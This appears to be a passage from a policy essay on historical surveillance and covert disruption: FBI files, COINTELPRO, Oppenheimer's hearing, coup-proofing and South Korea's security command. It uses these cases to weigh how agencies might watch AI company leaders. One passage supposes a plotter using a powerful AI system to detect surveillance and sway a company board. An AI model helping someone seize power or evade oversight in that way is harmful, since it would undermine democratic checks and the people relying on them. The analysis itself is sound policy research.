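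The FBI also collected information on people who could affect its own position. It routinely ran name checks on all newly elected governors and members of Congress. Bishop, whose division kept the results, said the division used them in its dealings with Congress, which included "selling" hostile members on "liking the FBI". Field offices added local rumours. In 1964, one office wrote to Hoover that a senator's supporters had supposedly offered a congressman $50,000 not to run against the senator. The FBI also kept a list of critics whom its staff were not to contact, and Hoover ordered a memorandum on each. The list eventually contained 332 names, including the mystery writer Rex Stout, who had written an unflattering novel about the FBI.

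In a speech in April 1971, Hale Boggs, the majority leader of the House of Representatives, argued that "the fear of surveillance" could compromise the freedom of people in public life as effectively as surveillance itself. He accused the House, including himself, of having kept silent out of fear. The committee concluded that members of Congress were right to believe that the FBI had derogatory material on politicians, though few could have known what it had on them personally. Even without a threat from the FBI, a politician in that position had to guess what it might release before deciding whether to criticise it.

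Politicians' fear of FBI files is difficult to prove, because people who keep quiet seldom record why. In the 1960s a Senate subcommittee under Edward Long investigated government wiretapping. The FBI's Cartha DeLoach visited Long, who told him that he did not plan to hold hearings on the FBI and agreed not to embarrass it. DeLoach reported that the FBI had "neutralized the threat". Long may have been afraid, or he may have admired the FBI or wanted to avoid conflict. The committee's staff described his subcommittee as apparently willing, and did not claim that DeLoach had used a file against him. The FBI's wiretapping escaped close scrutiny until the 1970s.

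Fear of surveillance would probably affect a president's critics more than it would affect company leaders considering a coup, although supporters of monitoring could argue that the fear is useful because it might deter plotters too. Criticism has to be public to have any effect, so a leader who opposes the president has to attract attention, while someone planning a coup already tries to avoid it. There would also be far more critics than plotters. A founder hiding an affair or an embarrassing investment might decide not to fund an opposition candidate, and outsiders wouldn't know that surveillance had influenced the decision.

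### Steel prices in 1962

Most of the people discussed so far were politicians, officials or journalists. Business leaders depend on the government in additional ways, and the steel dispute of 1962 shows how an FBI inquiry can add to other pressure on them. That April, US Steel and several other companies raised their prices by six dollars a ton at almost the same time. At a press conference on 11 April, President Kennedy called the increases an "irresponsible defiance of the public interest" that would raise living costs and hurt exports (quoted in JFK+50, *JFK Lambasts Steel Price Hikes*, 2020).

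Robert Kennedy then had the FBI interview a steel executive and several reporters. The executive, who worked for a competitor of US Steel, had reportedly said he saw no reason to raise prices shortly before his company raised them, and the reporters had written about his statement. According to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *JFK and Steel Bush and Oil*, agents woke journalists in the middle of the night. Meanwhile the Attorney General publicly asked whether US Steel was so dominant that the government should break it up. Officials telephoned board members of companies that had not yet raised their prices and made the administration's wishes clear. The government was also a large customer, and Alexander's *JFK Attacks the Steel Industry* (2017) recounts that the Defense Department would order steel only from companies that withdrew the increase. The largest companies gave way on 13 April,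 two days after the press conference.

The FBI had a plausible reason for the interviews. If an executive saw no need for higher prices and his company then matched its main rival's increase, the two companies might have colluded in violation of antitrust law. The Church Committee still listed the episode among its precedents for political abuse, noting that the FBI complied without question. The interviews may have had little effect on the outcome, because some producers had held their prices down and US Steel risked losing customers and government orders to them.

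The steel companies could afford the best lawyers in the country, and the night visits angered many commentators, but neither advantage gave the companies enough time. A company can fight an antitrust case for years, but it loses the income from a cancelled order immediately, and its directors may decide that a dispute with the president is not worth the lost income. The same would apply to an AI company that relied on government contracts, and its leader could have to give in even after winning the argument in the newspapers.

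### The sugar lobby

The government acted mostly in the open in the steel dispute, but in the sugar inquiry, begun a year earlier, it used secret surveillance and learned the other side's plans. Congress was due to decide in 1961 how much sugar each country could sell to the United States. That February, Robert Kennedy asked the FBI to find out what was behind the pressure on behalf of one foreign country, which the Church Committee did not name. He had good reason to ask, because American intelligence agencies considered the decision very important for relations with that country, and the FBI had heard that its representatives might be giving money or gifts to members of Congress and officials.

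*Warrantless FBI Electronic Surveillance* reports that the operation lasted about nine weeks in 1961 and three months in 1962. At its height, the FBI was using 12 wiretaps and three hidden microphones and following 11 people. Six taps were on Americans: three Agriculture Department officials, the clerk of the House Agriculture Committee, and two registered lobbyists. One lobbyist was a lawyer, and the FBI tapped ten telephone lines at his Washington firm to hear his calls. It also put a microphone in the New York hotel room where Harold Cooley, the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee, was to meet the foreign representatives. Robert Kennedy received a summary of that meeting, but it is unclear whether he knew how the FBI had obtained it.

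The surveillance found signs of possibly illegal influence, but no proof that anyone had paid an American official. It also produced detailed information about the bill's progress. One lobbyist claimed to have "the Republicans all lined up" in the Senate, and said which House committee members might still change their minds. Cooley complained that he had accomplished nothing and was struggling with another committee. These details mattered to the administration because it wanted its own sugar bill, which would give the executive more freedom to set each country's quota.

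After the bill passed in 1961, Robert Kennedy said there was no longer any justification for such an extensive investigation, and the FBI ended all but two of the taps and microphones. That timing fits the aim of understanding a foreign government's lobbying better than it fits the bribery inquiry, since any bribes would still have been crimes after the bill passed. An FBI review in 1966 concluded that the information had undoubtedly "contributed heavily to the administration's success". The review is unusually strong evidence that the information was politically useful, though the FBI had an interest in praising its own work.

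AI companies also employ lobbyists and outside law firms, and presidents have preferences about AI laws. If an agency tapped a company's lobbyist because it suspected an improper deal with a foreign government, it would also hear the company's vote counts and its private assessment of each legislator. If it tapped the lines of the lobbyist's firm, as the FBI did in 1962, it would hear conversations about the firm's other clients too. The agency could do the same to any well-connected lawyer the company hired.

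### Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance

Of all these targets, J. Robert Oppenheimer most resembles the head of an AI company. He directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and after the war he advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which oversaw nuclear technology. He opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, which he thought would be useful only against civilians, and preferred smaller battlefield weapons. This put him in conflict with Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the AEC in 1953. According to the Nuclear Museum, Oppenheimer had also humiliated Strauss at a congressional hearing some years earlier.

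In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the senior staff member of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to Hoover questioning Oppenheimer's loyalty. The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, and he asked for a hearing, which opened in April 1954. The government had some reason to look into his past, because he had had communist friends before the war and in 1943 had misled army security officers about an approach from a friend, Haakon Chevalier, about passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes David Griggs, a geophysicist who had advised the Air Force, telling the board that Oppenheimer was the only scientist he knew whose loyalty he had ever seriously doubted.

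The FBI's surveillance before Oppenheimer's hearing mainly helped the AEC prepare its case. FBI memorandums cited in the chapter 17 notes of Gregg Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb* show that wiretaps picked up Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. By late January 1954 Strauss was telling the FBI that the taps were "most helpful", because the AEC knew in advance what Oppenheimer was planning. The taps also revealed that Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, was advising the defence on strategy. In another call, an admiral's widow told Oppenheimer that the charges against him had caused her husband's death. The FBI obtained the admiral's medical records for Roger Robb, the AEC's lawyer, so that he could challenge her if she testified.

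FBI officials were uneasy about the tap. Three days before the hearing, one pointed out that it had produced "absolutely no information of security interest". His superior replied that Strauss wanted it to continue for about two weeks, until the hearing was over. Officials also worried that Oppenheimer's lawyers would exploit the matter if they learned of it. The FBI recognised that the tap intruded on legal advice, but kept listening because Strauss, an official outside the FBI, found it helpful.

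The AEC had other advantages. Brotherhood of the Bomb describes how Robb's side dropped an Air Force officer from its witness list after he conceded there was no evidence that Oppenheimer had tried to sabotage a programme for detecting nuclear tests. Gordon Gray, the chairman of the hearing board, was passing Robb damaging information a week before the proceedings began. When Oppenheimer's chief lawyer renewed his request for a security clearance in March, Strauss told his staff not to grant the lawyer an emergency clearance or delay the hearing while he waited.

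The AEC revoked Oppenheimer's clearance that summer. It could end his role in nuclear policy this way without proving a crime to a jury or putting him in prison. He had eminent supporters and good lawyers, and the *New York Times* reported the case on the second day of the hearing. But publicity could not restore his access to secrets, and he risked revealing his legal strategy to his opponents every time he discussed it with his lawyers by telephone.

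If the clearances proposed for AI company staff also applied to company leaders, an agency could exclude a founder from the company's most important work without charging him with anything. This power would have a proper use, because an unreliable leader should not have access to the most sensitive systems. But Oppenheimer's case suggests that a leader's opponents in a policy dispute should not decide on his clearance, and that the people who do decide should not receive recordings of his conversations with his lawyers.

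In December 2022 the Energy Department, which had inherited the AEC's responsibilities, vacated the 1954 decision on Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967. Its *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) acknowledged that the process had been flawed and had broken the AEC's own regulations, and that evidence of bias had since come to light.

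## COINTELPRO and the step from watching to disruption

Presidents and their aides mostly decided for themselves how to use the files the FBI sent them. Between 1956 and 1971, the FBI also acted on its files directly, in secret campaigns to break up political groups and discredit their leaders. It called these campaigns COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", because it had first used the methods against foreign spies. The Church Committee's staff, whose report *COINTELPRO* (1976) draws on more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents, preferred the term "covert action" because the targets were American citizens.

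### Five programmes

| Programme | Years | Main targets | Others it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party USA | 1956–71 | Party members | Civil rights leaders; opponents of a House committee that investigated communists |
| Socialist Workers Party | 1961–69 | Members and election candidates | Non-members who sponsored the same antiwar marches |
| White Hate | 1964–71 | 17 Ku Klux Klan organisations and nine similar groups | Few others |
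| Black Nationalist | 1967–71 | The Nation of Islam, the Black Panther Party and others | Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference; most black student groups |
| New Left | 1968–71 | Antiwar and radical student groups | Antioch College; students protesting against censorship of a campus newspaper |

The FBI defined its COINTELPRO targets loosely. The supervisor of the New Left programme described his target as "more or less an attitude", and the FBI classed King's nonviolent organisation as a "hate group". It apparently added the Socialist Workers Party out of fairness, because it already had a programme against the rival Communists. Only the White Hate programme kept closely to its original list of targets, and the FBI attributed this to its good informants inside the Klan.

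An action began as a written proposal from a field office. At headquarters, the agent supervising the programme recommended approval or refusal and sent it upwards. Only an assistant director or someone more senior could approve it, and many proposals went to Hoover. Officials there worried most about "embarrassment to the Bureau", which covered both public criticism and the target finding out that the FBI was involved. Agents therefore typed anonymous letters on shop-bought stationery.

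Supervisors weighed the harm to the target against the expected gain, but nobody in this process represented the people who would be harmed. The New Left supervisor testified that before approving an anonymous letter to someone's husband or wife, he would ask what the FBI stood to gain if the couple separated, and "is it worth it?"

Field offices proposed 3,247 actions and headquarters approved 2,370, or nearly three in four. More than half of the approved actions targeted the Communist Party. Offices reported results for only 527 approved actions, or 22 per cent, although headquarters had told them to claim credit whenever they were unsure whether an action had caused an outcome. Agents who reported a good result often received a commendation or a cash award.

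### Acting because the law could not

FBI officials told the Church Committee that they had resorted to covert action because the law could not deal with the targets. The head of the COINTELPRO unit said that Supreme Court rulings had made it impossible to prosecute Communists under the Smith Act, a 1940 law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government. But the main rulings came in 1957, after the programme began in August 1956. The committee's staff suggested that he might have been thinking of an earlier case.

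The complaint was more justified in the South, where Klansmen were murdering civil rights workers, federal statutes were inadequate, and local police often would not cooperate. On university campuses, the FBI was frustrated mainly because administrators refused to call the police.

One supervisor, franker than his colleagues, doubted that Congress could ever have given the FBI legal power to stop organisations from growing, "because of something called the United States Constitution". The law deliberately protected these groups' right to recruit members and make speeches, yet about 18 per cent of approved actions were direct attempts to stop people from speaking, teaching, publishing or meeting.

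Officials watching AI companies could feel the same frustration. If they discovered the lawful tampering in Forethought's example, they would have nobody to prosecute. COINTELPRO suggests that some would then look for an unofficial way to stop the person responsible.

The Klan programme is the best evidence in favour of covert action. FBI witnesses considered it highly effective, and it used relatively few of the most harmful tactics. But the witnesses were judging their own work, and the unit's chief conceded that ordinary methods might eventually have succeeded, though perhaps not as well or as quickly. None of the witnesses thought the New Left programme had been generally effective.

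### What the tactics attacked

The FBI contacted employers 84 times. In one case it wanted to close a student newspaper that two university instructors supported with money and advice. It sent a university official an anonymous letter threatening to expose the instructors unless the university made them stop. The field office reported that the university's president had put both instructors on probation, which would prevent them from getting a pay rise.

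Agents used informants' reports about people's private lives to break up marriages. The St Louis office learned that a man had been asking suspicious questions about his wife, an officer in a civil rights group with black and white members. The informants did not know whether she was having an affair, but the office sent him a crude anonymous letter anyway. Four months later it listed the couple's separation as a "tangible result", while admitting that the letter was probably not the only cause. When the committee's staff asked the woman whether her group had been violent, she was shocked and said she was a pacifist.

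The FBI sometimes used true information to attack a group's funding. A Klan member was selling insurance to other members and paying part of the premium refunds into the Klan's treasury. The FBI told the insurance company, which cancelled the policies. In another case, a black student organisation asked the Episcopal Church to pay for a school. FBI agents posing as local businessmen wrote to the church, falsely claiming that the organisation had asked them to help it steal the money.

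The FBI also kept a list of friendly journalists who would not reveal the source of their material. It secretly supplied a Miami television station with material for a documentary on the Nation of Islam, a black separatist religious movement, and estimated that 200,000 people watched the program. It later reported that visitors to the movement's weekly meetings had fallen by half.

Tax inquiries had the advantage of looking routine. The FBI obtained an activist professor's tax returns and used a contact in a regional tax office to arrange an audit. It wanted the audit to coincide with his meetings to plan protests at the 1968 Democratic convention. Ten years earlier, the FBI had reported in a briefing paper for President Eisenhower's cabinet that 262 tax investigations began after it gave the Internal Revenue Service the names of Communist officials. The FBI had chosen these people for their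 politics, though some of them may well have owed tax.

Agents destroyed trust within groups by spreading false rumours that a member was an informant. In San Diego, a real informant cast suspicion on a man who advised people about the military draft, and the field office reported that his colleagues had "completely ostracized" him. The tactic was far more dangerous in the Black Panther Party, which the FBI believed had murdered two suspected informants. In February 1971 headquarters rejected one such proposal because it might get the target killed, but it approved two similar ones the following month. The section chief, George Moore, said he knew of no deaths from the tactic. When asked whether this was luck or planning, he answered that "it just happened that way".

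The FBI also encouraged violence between the Panthers and a rival black nationalist group called US. Field offices listed at least four assaults, two of them on women, as results of COINTELPRO actions. In May 1970, after members of US had killed four Panthers, the Los Angeles office planned to tell US where and when the Panthers would be meeting, according to the Church Committee's final report.

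### The campaign against Martin Luther King

King was the most prominent person the FBI tried to destroy. In 1962 it opened a security investigation of his organisation because it suspected that two of his advisers were communists. King had already annoyed Hoover by commenting in 1959 on how few black agents the FBI employed, and in 1962 he criticised the bureau for failing to pursue civil rights violations in the South.

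The FBI's specialists did not find the threat Hoover expected. That April its Atlanta office reported no significant communist influence on King, and in August 1963 the Domestic Intelligence Division concluded that the Communist Party had largely failed to win control over black Americans. Hoover replied that the same experts had once assured him Fidel Castro was not a communist. Days later, after King's "I Have a Dream" speech, the division's head, William Sullivan, wrote that "the Director is correct" and that the FBI must "mark him now" as a danger to national security.

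A House committee that later investigated King's assassination questioned agents from the division, who still stood by their original finding. The committee concluded in its report, reproduced in the National Archives' *Findings on MLK Assassination*, that the campaign lasted so long and became so intense only because Hoover personally disliked King. It added that the early investigations also reflected a wider fear of communist infiltration, which some members of Congress encouraged.

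In December 1963 FBI officials met for nine hours at headquarters to discuss "neutralizing King as an effective Negro leader". About two weeks later, agents hid a microphone in King's hotel room in Washington, and over the next two years they installed at least 14 more around the country. Attorney General Robert Kennedy had already approved wiretaps on King's telephones. The FBI examined King's tax returns and looked for a secret foreign bank account. Sullivan proposed choosing a new leader for black Americans to follow once the FBI had discredited King.

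In November 1964, a few days after Hoover told reporters that King was the country's "most notorious liar", the FBI anonymously mailed King a tape from the hidden microphones. An enclosed letter threatened to expose his private life, gave him 34 days and said "there is only one thing left for you to do". His associates said he took this as an attempt to drive him to suicide. Sullivan testified that Hoover had authorised the package, but the two men had fallen out before he testified, and the House committee could not establish who was responsible.

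The FBI also tried to weaken King's support from other people and institutions. It apparently offered the tapes to journalists, tried to persuade two colleges not to give him honorary degrees, and asked a cardinal to stop him from meeting the Pope. It tried to undermine receptions for him in Europe when he went to collect the Nobel Peace Prize. *Bureau Clergyman* (2018) describes how the FBI worked with a well-known black minister, Elder Lightfoot Solomon Michaux, to discredit him. In 1966 the FBI learned that the Ford Foundation might give King's organisation three million dollars, and asked a former agent, by then a senior official at the Ford Motor Company, to try to block the grant.

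After King turned publicly against the Vietnam War, President Lyndon Johnson wanted to hear more about him from Hoover. According to APM Reports' *King's FBI File*, Hoover and the FBI sent the White House a steady stream of intelligence on King's activities. The campaign continued after King was assassinated in April 1968. Agents proposed ways to harass his widow, and officials tried to keep his birthday from becoming a national holiday. The House committee found no evidence that anyone in the FBI had intentionally helped cause his death.

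### Harm as insurance

A month before King's death, FBI headquarters told field offices to prevent the rise of a "messiah" who could unite militant black nationalists. It named King as a candidate if he were to "abandon his supposed 'obedience' to 'white, liberal doctrines'", meaning nonviolence. The FBI was trying to ruin King over a turn to violence that he had not made and had opposed throughout his career.

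The harm to King was immediate, but it could bring a benefit only if he would otherwise have given up nonviolence, then won over the militants, and then led them into violence. If each step had a one in ten chance once the previous one had happened, which is a generous guess, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand, and the FBI would have to ruin about a thousand such leaders to stop one. King could not have reassured the FBI by remaining peaceful, because it already regarded his nonviolence as only "supposed".

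The FBI applied similar reasoning to Elijah Muhammad, who led the Nation of Islam. Moore testified that Muhammad had kept his followers off the streets during the riots of 1967 and 1968, but Moore still justified the programme by the movement's "potential", because Muhammad had disciplined followers who would act whenever he told them to. The head of a frontier AI company would have this kind of potential by controlling a powerful system, whatever they intended to do with it.

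The argument for acting early is stronger against suspected coup plotters than it was against King, because a state can prosecute rioters after a riot but couldn't prosecute plotters who had taken control of the prosecutors. The loss would also be so large that even a one in a thousand chance of a coup might seem to justify ruining somebody's career. But the same calculation would justify ruining every leader with similar power, including generals and the president, so it gives an agency no good way to choose among them.

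Secret disruption could also make a coup more likely. Kastner's chief executive already fears that the government will push him aside, and a leader who discovered that an agency was turning the board against them would have more reason to fear this. A rule that nobody may use the most powerful systems alone would also reduce the danger early, and would do little harm to a leader who was not plotting anything.

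Sometimes the FBI had a lawful way to prevent the act it feared. In 1967 an underground newspaper advertised for a pilot to drop flowers on the Pentagon during an antiwar rally. An agent answered the advertisement and posed as a pilot until the publisher arrived at the airport with 200 pounds of flowers and found that he had no pilot. The FBI later defended this as preventing a dangerous flight. The committee's staff replied that if the flight was illegal, agents could have arrested those involved at the airport.

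### Burglary, press reports and lawsuits

On 8 March 1971, burglars stole documents from a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, which the press then published. Some carried the heading "COINTELPRO", a word unknown outside the FBI. Seven weeks after the burglary, the FBI ended all its COINTELPRO programmes, citing "security reasons". Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, sued for more documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Justice Department released some in late 1973.

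The FBI's inspectors did not restrain the programmes. The official who ran the Inspection Division testified that his job was to check whether offices were pursuing COINTELPRO effectively, and that he did not examine whether it was proper.

A few officials outside the FBI had received hints of the programmes. In 1958 Hoover wrote to the Attorney General and a White House adviser that the FBI was promoting "disruption" within the Communist Party. In 1965 he told Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach that the FBI was taking every opportunity to disrupt the Klan, and Katzenbach congratulated him on the FBI's work against the Klan. Katzenbach later testified that he did not remember the exchange and had never imagined such sustained misconduct. Hoover's letters had left out the most harmful tactics, and the Church Committee found no record that any recipient asked for more detail. The FBI could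 not show that it had told anyone outside the Bureau about the other three programmes.

Exposure did not end the practice completely. In the order closing the program, headquarters still allowed offices to propose similar actions in "exceptional circumstances". When the committee asked about later cases, the FBI at first reported none and then found two. The committee discovered a third, in which the FBI had given friendly newspapers information on a lawyer's political background to discredit him and his client.

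The Justice Department held its own inquiry in 1974, but its lawyers worked mainly from summaries the FBI had prepared. They advised against a criminal investigation, partly because they considered the interference with free speech "insubstantial". Congress and the Attorney General introduced reforms only after these disclosures.

### What would work against a company leader

Several of the tactics could easily be used against the head of an AI company. An AI company needs repeated investment to pay for computing power, so a leak suggesting its leader was dishonest or under investigation could do serious damage. The FBI tried something similar with a professor whose university relied on a foundation. It suggested to a contact at the foundation that he raise doubts about the professor's job. The university told the foundation it would not renew the professor's contract, but he kept teaching,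 and the FBI sent the foundation more material the next year.

A board of directors would be a natural target for the same kind of anonymous letter. Directors can dismiss a chief executive and usually have a duty to look into serious allegations, so they could not safely ignore a detailed letter. The FBI also had contacts inside large companies. In 1970 it learned that clergymen and university teachers had bought shares in a corporation so they could protest its war production at the annual meeting, and it passed their plans to a source in the company's management. The FBI was helping the company in that case, but it could also use such a source against a chief executive.

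Regulatory and tax inquiries would be even easier to prompt. Moore said that the FBI did not normally care about breaches of health or licensing rules, but under COINTELPRO it asked informants to look for them and made sure that someone reported them. AI companies must follow rules on data centres, exports, securities and employment, and an agency that searched long enough would probably find a breach. An agency could also use immigration law. In 1968 the immigration service deported a professor at the FBI's prompting, and many AI researchers and founders are immigrants.

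The Church Committee noted that an employer could dismiss an anonymous letter as the work of a crank, but would take notice if an FBI agent came to ask questions. An agency could therefore do more damage by interviewing a company's main investors about its founder than by sending them an anonymous letter, and it could truthfully describe the interviews as investigation.

Other COINTELPRO tactics would work poorly against the leaders of AI companies. The FBI filled in 217 false offers of accommodation to send demonstrators to nonexistent addresses in Chicago, and it contacted the landlord of two small newspapers to try to get them evicted. Tactics like these would hardly affect a large company. Getting a leader dismissed would be difficult if they controlled most of the voting shares, and the tactics that provoked gang violence have no obvious equivalent. A rumour that an executive was informing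 for the government might still isolate them from colleagues, but it would not put them in the physical danger that a Black Panther faced.

### Whether power would protect them

One could object that COINTELPRO worked because its targets were weak. Most were students, radicals and members of small parties, whereas AI company leaders have money, lawyers and friends in Congress. There is some evidence for this. In 1966 the FBI arranged for a state alcohol agency to raid a Democratic fundraiser because the FBI disliked two of the candidates who would attend. The agency called off the raid because of the "political ramifications", as its recent raid on a fire department's fundraiser had caused an outcry.

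King had won the Nobel Prize, and *Time* had named him Man of the Year. When two other civil rights leaders went to Washington to ask the FBI to stop its campaign against him, officials told them that if King wanted war, they were prepared to give it to him. His prominence was one of the FBI's reasons for attacking him, and a company leader whom a president considered a serious rival would be in a similar position.

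Good lawyers could help a leader only if the leader knew about the campaign, and even a victory in court might come too late. In 1960 anonymous calls from the FBI led a university to cancel a lecture by a speaker with communist sponsors. The sponsors sued and won, and the lecture went ahead. FBI headquarters still congratulated the field office, because the sponsors had paid legal fees and received bad publicity. A rich company could afford the fees, but its investors might leave before a judge ruled.

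Surveillance and disruption would also be less effective against a real plotter than against an innocent leader. A plotter who secretly controlled the kind of AI that Forethought describes could use it to detect surveillance, trace a forged letter and persuade the board to ignore the letter. A leader who had only annoyed the president would lack that advantage and be much easier to damage.

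## Agencies that guard against coups and the rulers who control them

The FBI's targets were mostly political movements with little chance of seizing the government. Many other states, most of them dictatorships, have built forces and agencies specifically to stop coups. Political scientists have studied how well these protect rulers, and South Korea and Israel provide recent evidence of how leaders can misuse them in a democracy.

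### Rival forces and overlapping agencies

Saddam Hussein's army never overthrew him after an American-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991, though many observers expected it to. In *Coup-proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) compared Iraq with Saudi Arabia and Syria to explain how their regimes survived. All three exploited family, ethnic or religious loyalties and kept a second army alongside the regular one. They ran several internal security agencies with overlapping duties, which watched one another as well as the army. They also encouraged professional skill in the regular forces and spent enough to sustain all these measures.

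A ruler who relies on a single agency to watch for plots has no independent way to check what its chief reports or whether the chief is loyal. If two agencies cover the same ground, each has a reason to expose the other. An officer planning a coup must then recruit accomplices without alerting either agency, and his troops may still meet the second army on their way to the palace.

Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so his comparison cannot show how often the same measures failed elsewhere. Broader studies have produced conflicting results. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* finds that coups in the Middle East and North Africa became rarer between 1950 and 2013, but that the risk remained high even for rulers who held power for a long time. This suggests that the measures helped rulers stay in power longer without making officers less inclined to rebel. Jonathan Powell found in his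 doctoral dissertation that coup-proofing does prevent coups but weakens the army, and that authoritarian rulers who combined strong coup-proofing with a high risk of a coup were more likely to face an insurgency.

*Counterbalancing* is the use of presidential guards, militarised police or militias to offset the regular army. A 2018 article by Erica De Bruin, which Hamilton College summarises, combines 16 case studies with data on security forces in many countries over several decades. It found that counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gave some soldiers a reason to resist the plotters, but was not associated with fewer attempts. *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin, 2020) adds that resentment in the regular army can provoke new attempts, and that a failed coup can escalate into civil war. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo had also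 found little sign in earlier research that counterbalancing prevents coups.

A new guard force can make coups less likely to succeed but still leave a ruler in more danger if it provokes more attempts. Nearly half of coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. The other figures in this example are invented. If a ruler faces a 4 per cent chance of an attempt each year and half of attempts succeed, the yearly risk of losing power is 2 per cent. A new guard force that cuts the success rate to 30 per cent lowers the risk to 1.2 per cent. But if the army's anger at the new force raises the chance of an attempt to 7 per cent, the risk becomes 2.1 per cent, slightly higher than it was without the force.

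De Bruin attributes the protection to armed people who are willing to fight. An intelligence agency reading a founder's messages provides nothing similar. The evidence from these studies that surveillance itself prevents coups is much weaker, because it comes mainly from Quinlivan's three cases. The finding about resentment somewhat supports the worry that surveillance could provoke company leaders, although officers with tanks can act on a grievance far more easily than executives can.

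### When the guard becomes the threat

A force strong enough to protect a government can also overthrow it, a problem political scientists call the *guardianship dilemma*. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) use a mathematical model to argue that a strong enemy gives a general a reason to stay loyal, because if he seizes power he also takes over the fight against that enemy. They reject the usual conclusion that a ruler who faces strong enemies must build a strong army and accept a higher risk of a coup.

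In a simplified version of this reasoning, the general rebels if *c × d × V* is greater than *s × W*. Here *c* is the chance that the coup succeeds, *d* is the chance of then defeating the enemy, and *V* is how much he values ruling. If he stays loyal, *s* is the chance of defeating the enemy and *W* is how much he values keeping his post. Suppose that *c* is 0.6, *V* is 10 and *W* is 5. With no serious enemy, *d* and *s* are both 1, so rebelling is worth 6 and loyalty 5, and he rebels. Against a strong enemy, *s* might be 0.8 for a united army and *d* only 0.5 for an army that a coup has just divided. Rebelling is then worth 3 and loyalty 4, so he stays loyal.

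A general acts on his own view of the enemy. If he knows that the enemy is weaker than the ruler believes, he may command a large army and have little reason to stay loyal. McMahon and Slantchev therefore attribute the danger to uncertainty about how serious a threat is. An intelligence chief is especially well placed to exploit this uncertainty, because the agency supplies the ruler's estimate of the threat. If an agency were the government's main source on what AI company leaders were planning, its chief could exaggerate the threat to gain money and powers, and few people outside the agency could contradict him.

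A guard can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the ruler from an uprising.

Syria, one of Quinlivan's three cases, had a serious crisis of this kind. In 1984 Rifaat al-Assad, who commanded one of the regime's parallel forces, moved troops into Damascus while his brother, President Hafez al-Assad, was recovering from an illness. The president regained control and sent Rifaat abroad. Rifaat had his command because he was the president's brother and presumably trustworthy.

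### Violence by divided secret police

Rivalry between security agencies may protect a ruler but put everyone else in more danger. *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016), by the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens, compares the agencies of dictators in Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea. A dictator who mainly fears other members of the elite tends to build a system that is both *fragmented*, with several competing agencies, and *exclusive*, with recruits from a narrow group he trusts. One who mainly fears popular unrest needs a single agency with recruits and informants from all parts of society. Greitens calls this the "coercive dilemma", because a ruler cannot build the best defence against both threats at once.

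Fragmented, exclusive agencies tend to be more violent because their officers compete for the ruler's favour, so they gain by producing arrests and confessions, and because they have few ties to the people they are hurting. They also lack informants across society and struggle to tell who is organising resistance, so they arrest or kill people more indiscriminately.

Levels of violence vary greatly between dictatorships. Greitens cites 18 deaths a year under Brazil's military government and 1,280 a year under Argentina's, about 70 times as many in a country with roughly a quarter of the population. The evidence that the design of the secret police affects the level of violence comes from the three Asian cases, where Greitens could follow how each system changed over time. Three countries are a small sample, and the figures for Brazil and Argentina alone do not show that design caused the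 difference between them.

An American agency watching AI companies would be very unlikely to kill on that scale, but similar problems with incentives and information are more plausible. The FBI rewarded agents for COINTELPRO results in much the same way, and a small unit that a president picked for loyalty might know too little about the industry to tell a plot from ordinary commercial secrecy.

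### South Korea's counterintelligence command

General Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in May 1961 with the support of only part of the army, so he needed to watch the rest. Within weeks, according to the Middle East Institute, he set up a garrison command in the capital to suppress any counter-coup, and the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA), which brought military intelligence under his direct control. The army's own counterintelligence service became the Military Security Command in 1977. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chon tightens his firm grip on country* (1980) reported that the security command had agents everywhere in the armed forces and kept files on every officer.

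Both agencies turned on the people they were supposed to protect. On 26 October 1979 the head of the KCIA killed Park and the chief of Park's bodyguard. The government declared martial law, which gave great power to the head of the military command, Chun Doo-hwan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *National Intelligence Service*. Chun ran the investigation into the killing, and on 12 December his group arrested the army chief of staff, who was in charge of martial law. By April 1980 Chun had also taken over the KCIA, according to Country Studies' *General Chun Doo Hwan*.

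Through the command, Chun had files on the officers who might resist his coup, and he had agents in their units. The murder inquiry also gave him a pretext for arresting a superior. Because he controlled the command, he did not have to hide his plot from it, as an officer elsewhere in the army would have.

After South Korea became a democracy in the late 1980s, its politicians tried several times to bring the command under control. In 1993 President Kim Young-sam stopped holding private meetings with its commander and put the defence minister in charge of it. Under two later presidents, the command again spied on government critics and trade union members and manipulated debate online. The command prepared for martial law in 2017, while the Constitutional Court was deciding whether to remove President Park Geun-hye. Aju Daily reported that the plan involved sending troops to 494 places and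 controlling parliament and the press.

The next government dissolved the command in 2018 and created a successor, which it barred from interfering in politics or spying on civilians, but these limits did not hold. A lawmaker quoted in Asia News Network's *South Korea's Defence Counterintelligence Command to disband after 49 years* said that President Yoon Suk Yeol's administration had restored 12 of the 47 functions that the reformers had scrapped. His party, which now governs, opposed Yoon, but the command's conduct in 2024 makes his general complaint credible.

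Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. *Defense ministry to dismantle counterintelligence command* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the command, by then called the Defense Counterintelligence Command, sent staff to the National Election Commission to look into allegations of electoral fraud and helped with plans to detain politicians. According to *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (Choi Ki-chul, 최기철, 2026), a Korean-language report of the later verdict, the command's head, Yeo In-hyung, had met Yoon several times beforehand. Yeo's notes covered the arrest of 14 prominent people, places to hold them and the seizure of the election commission's servers.

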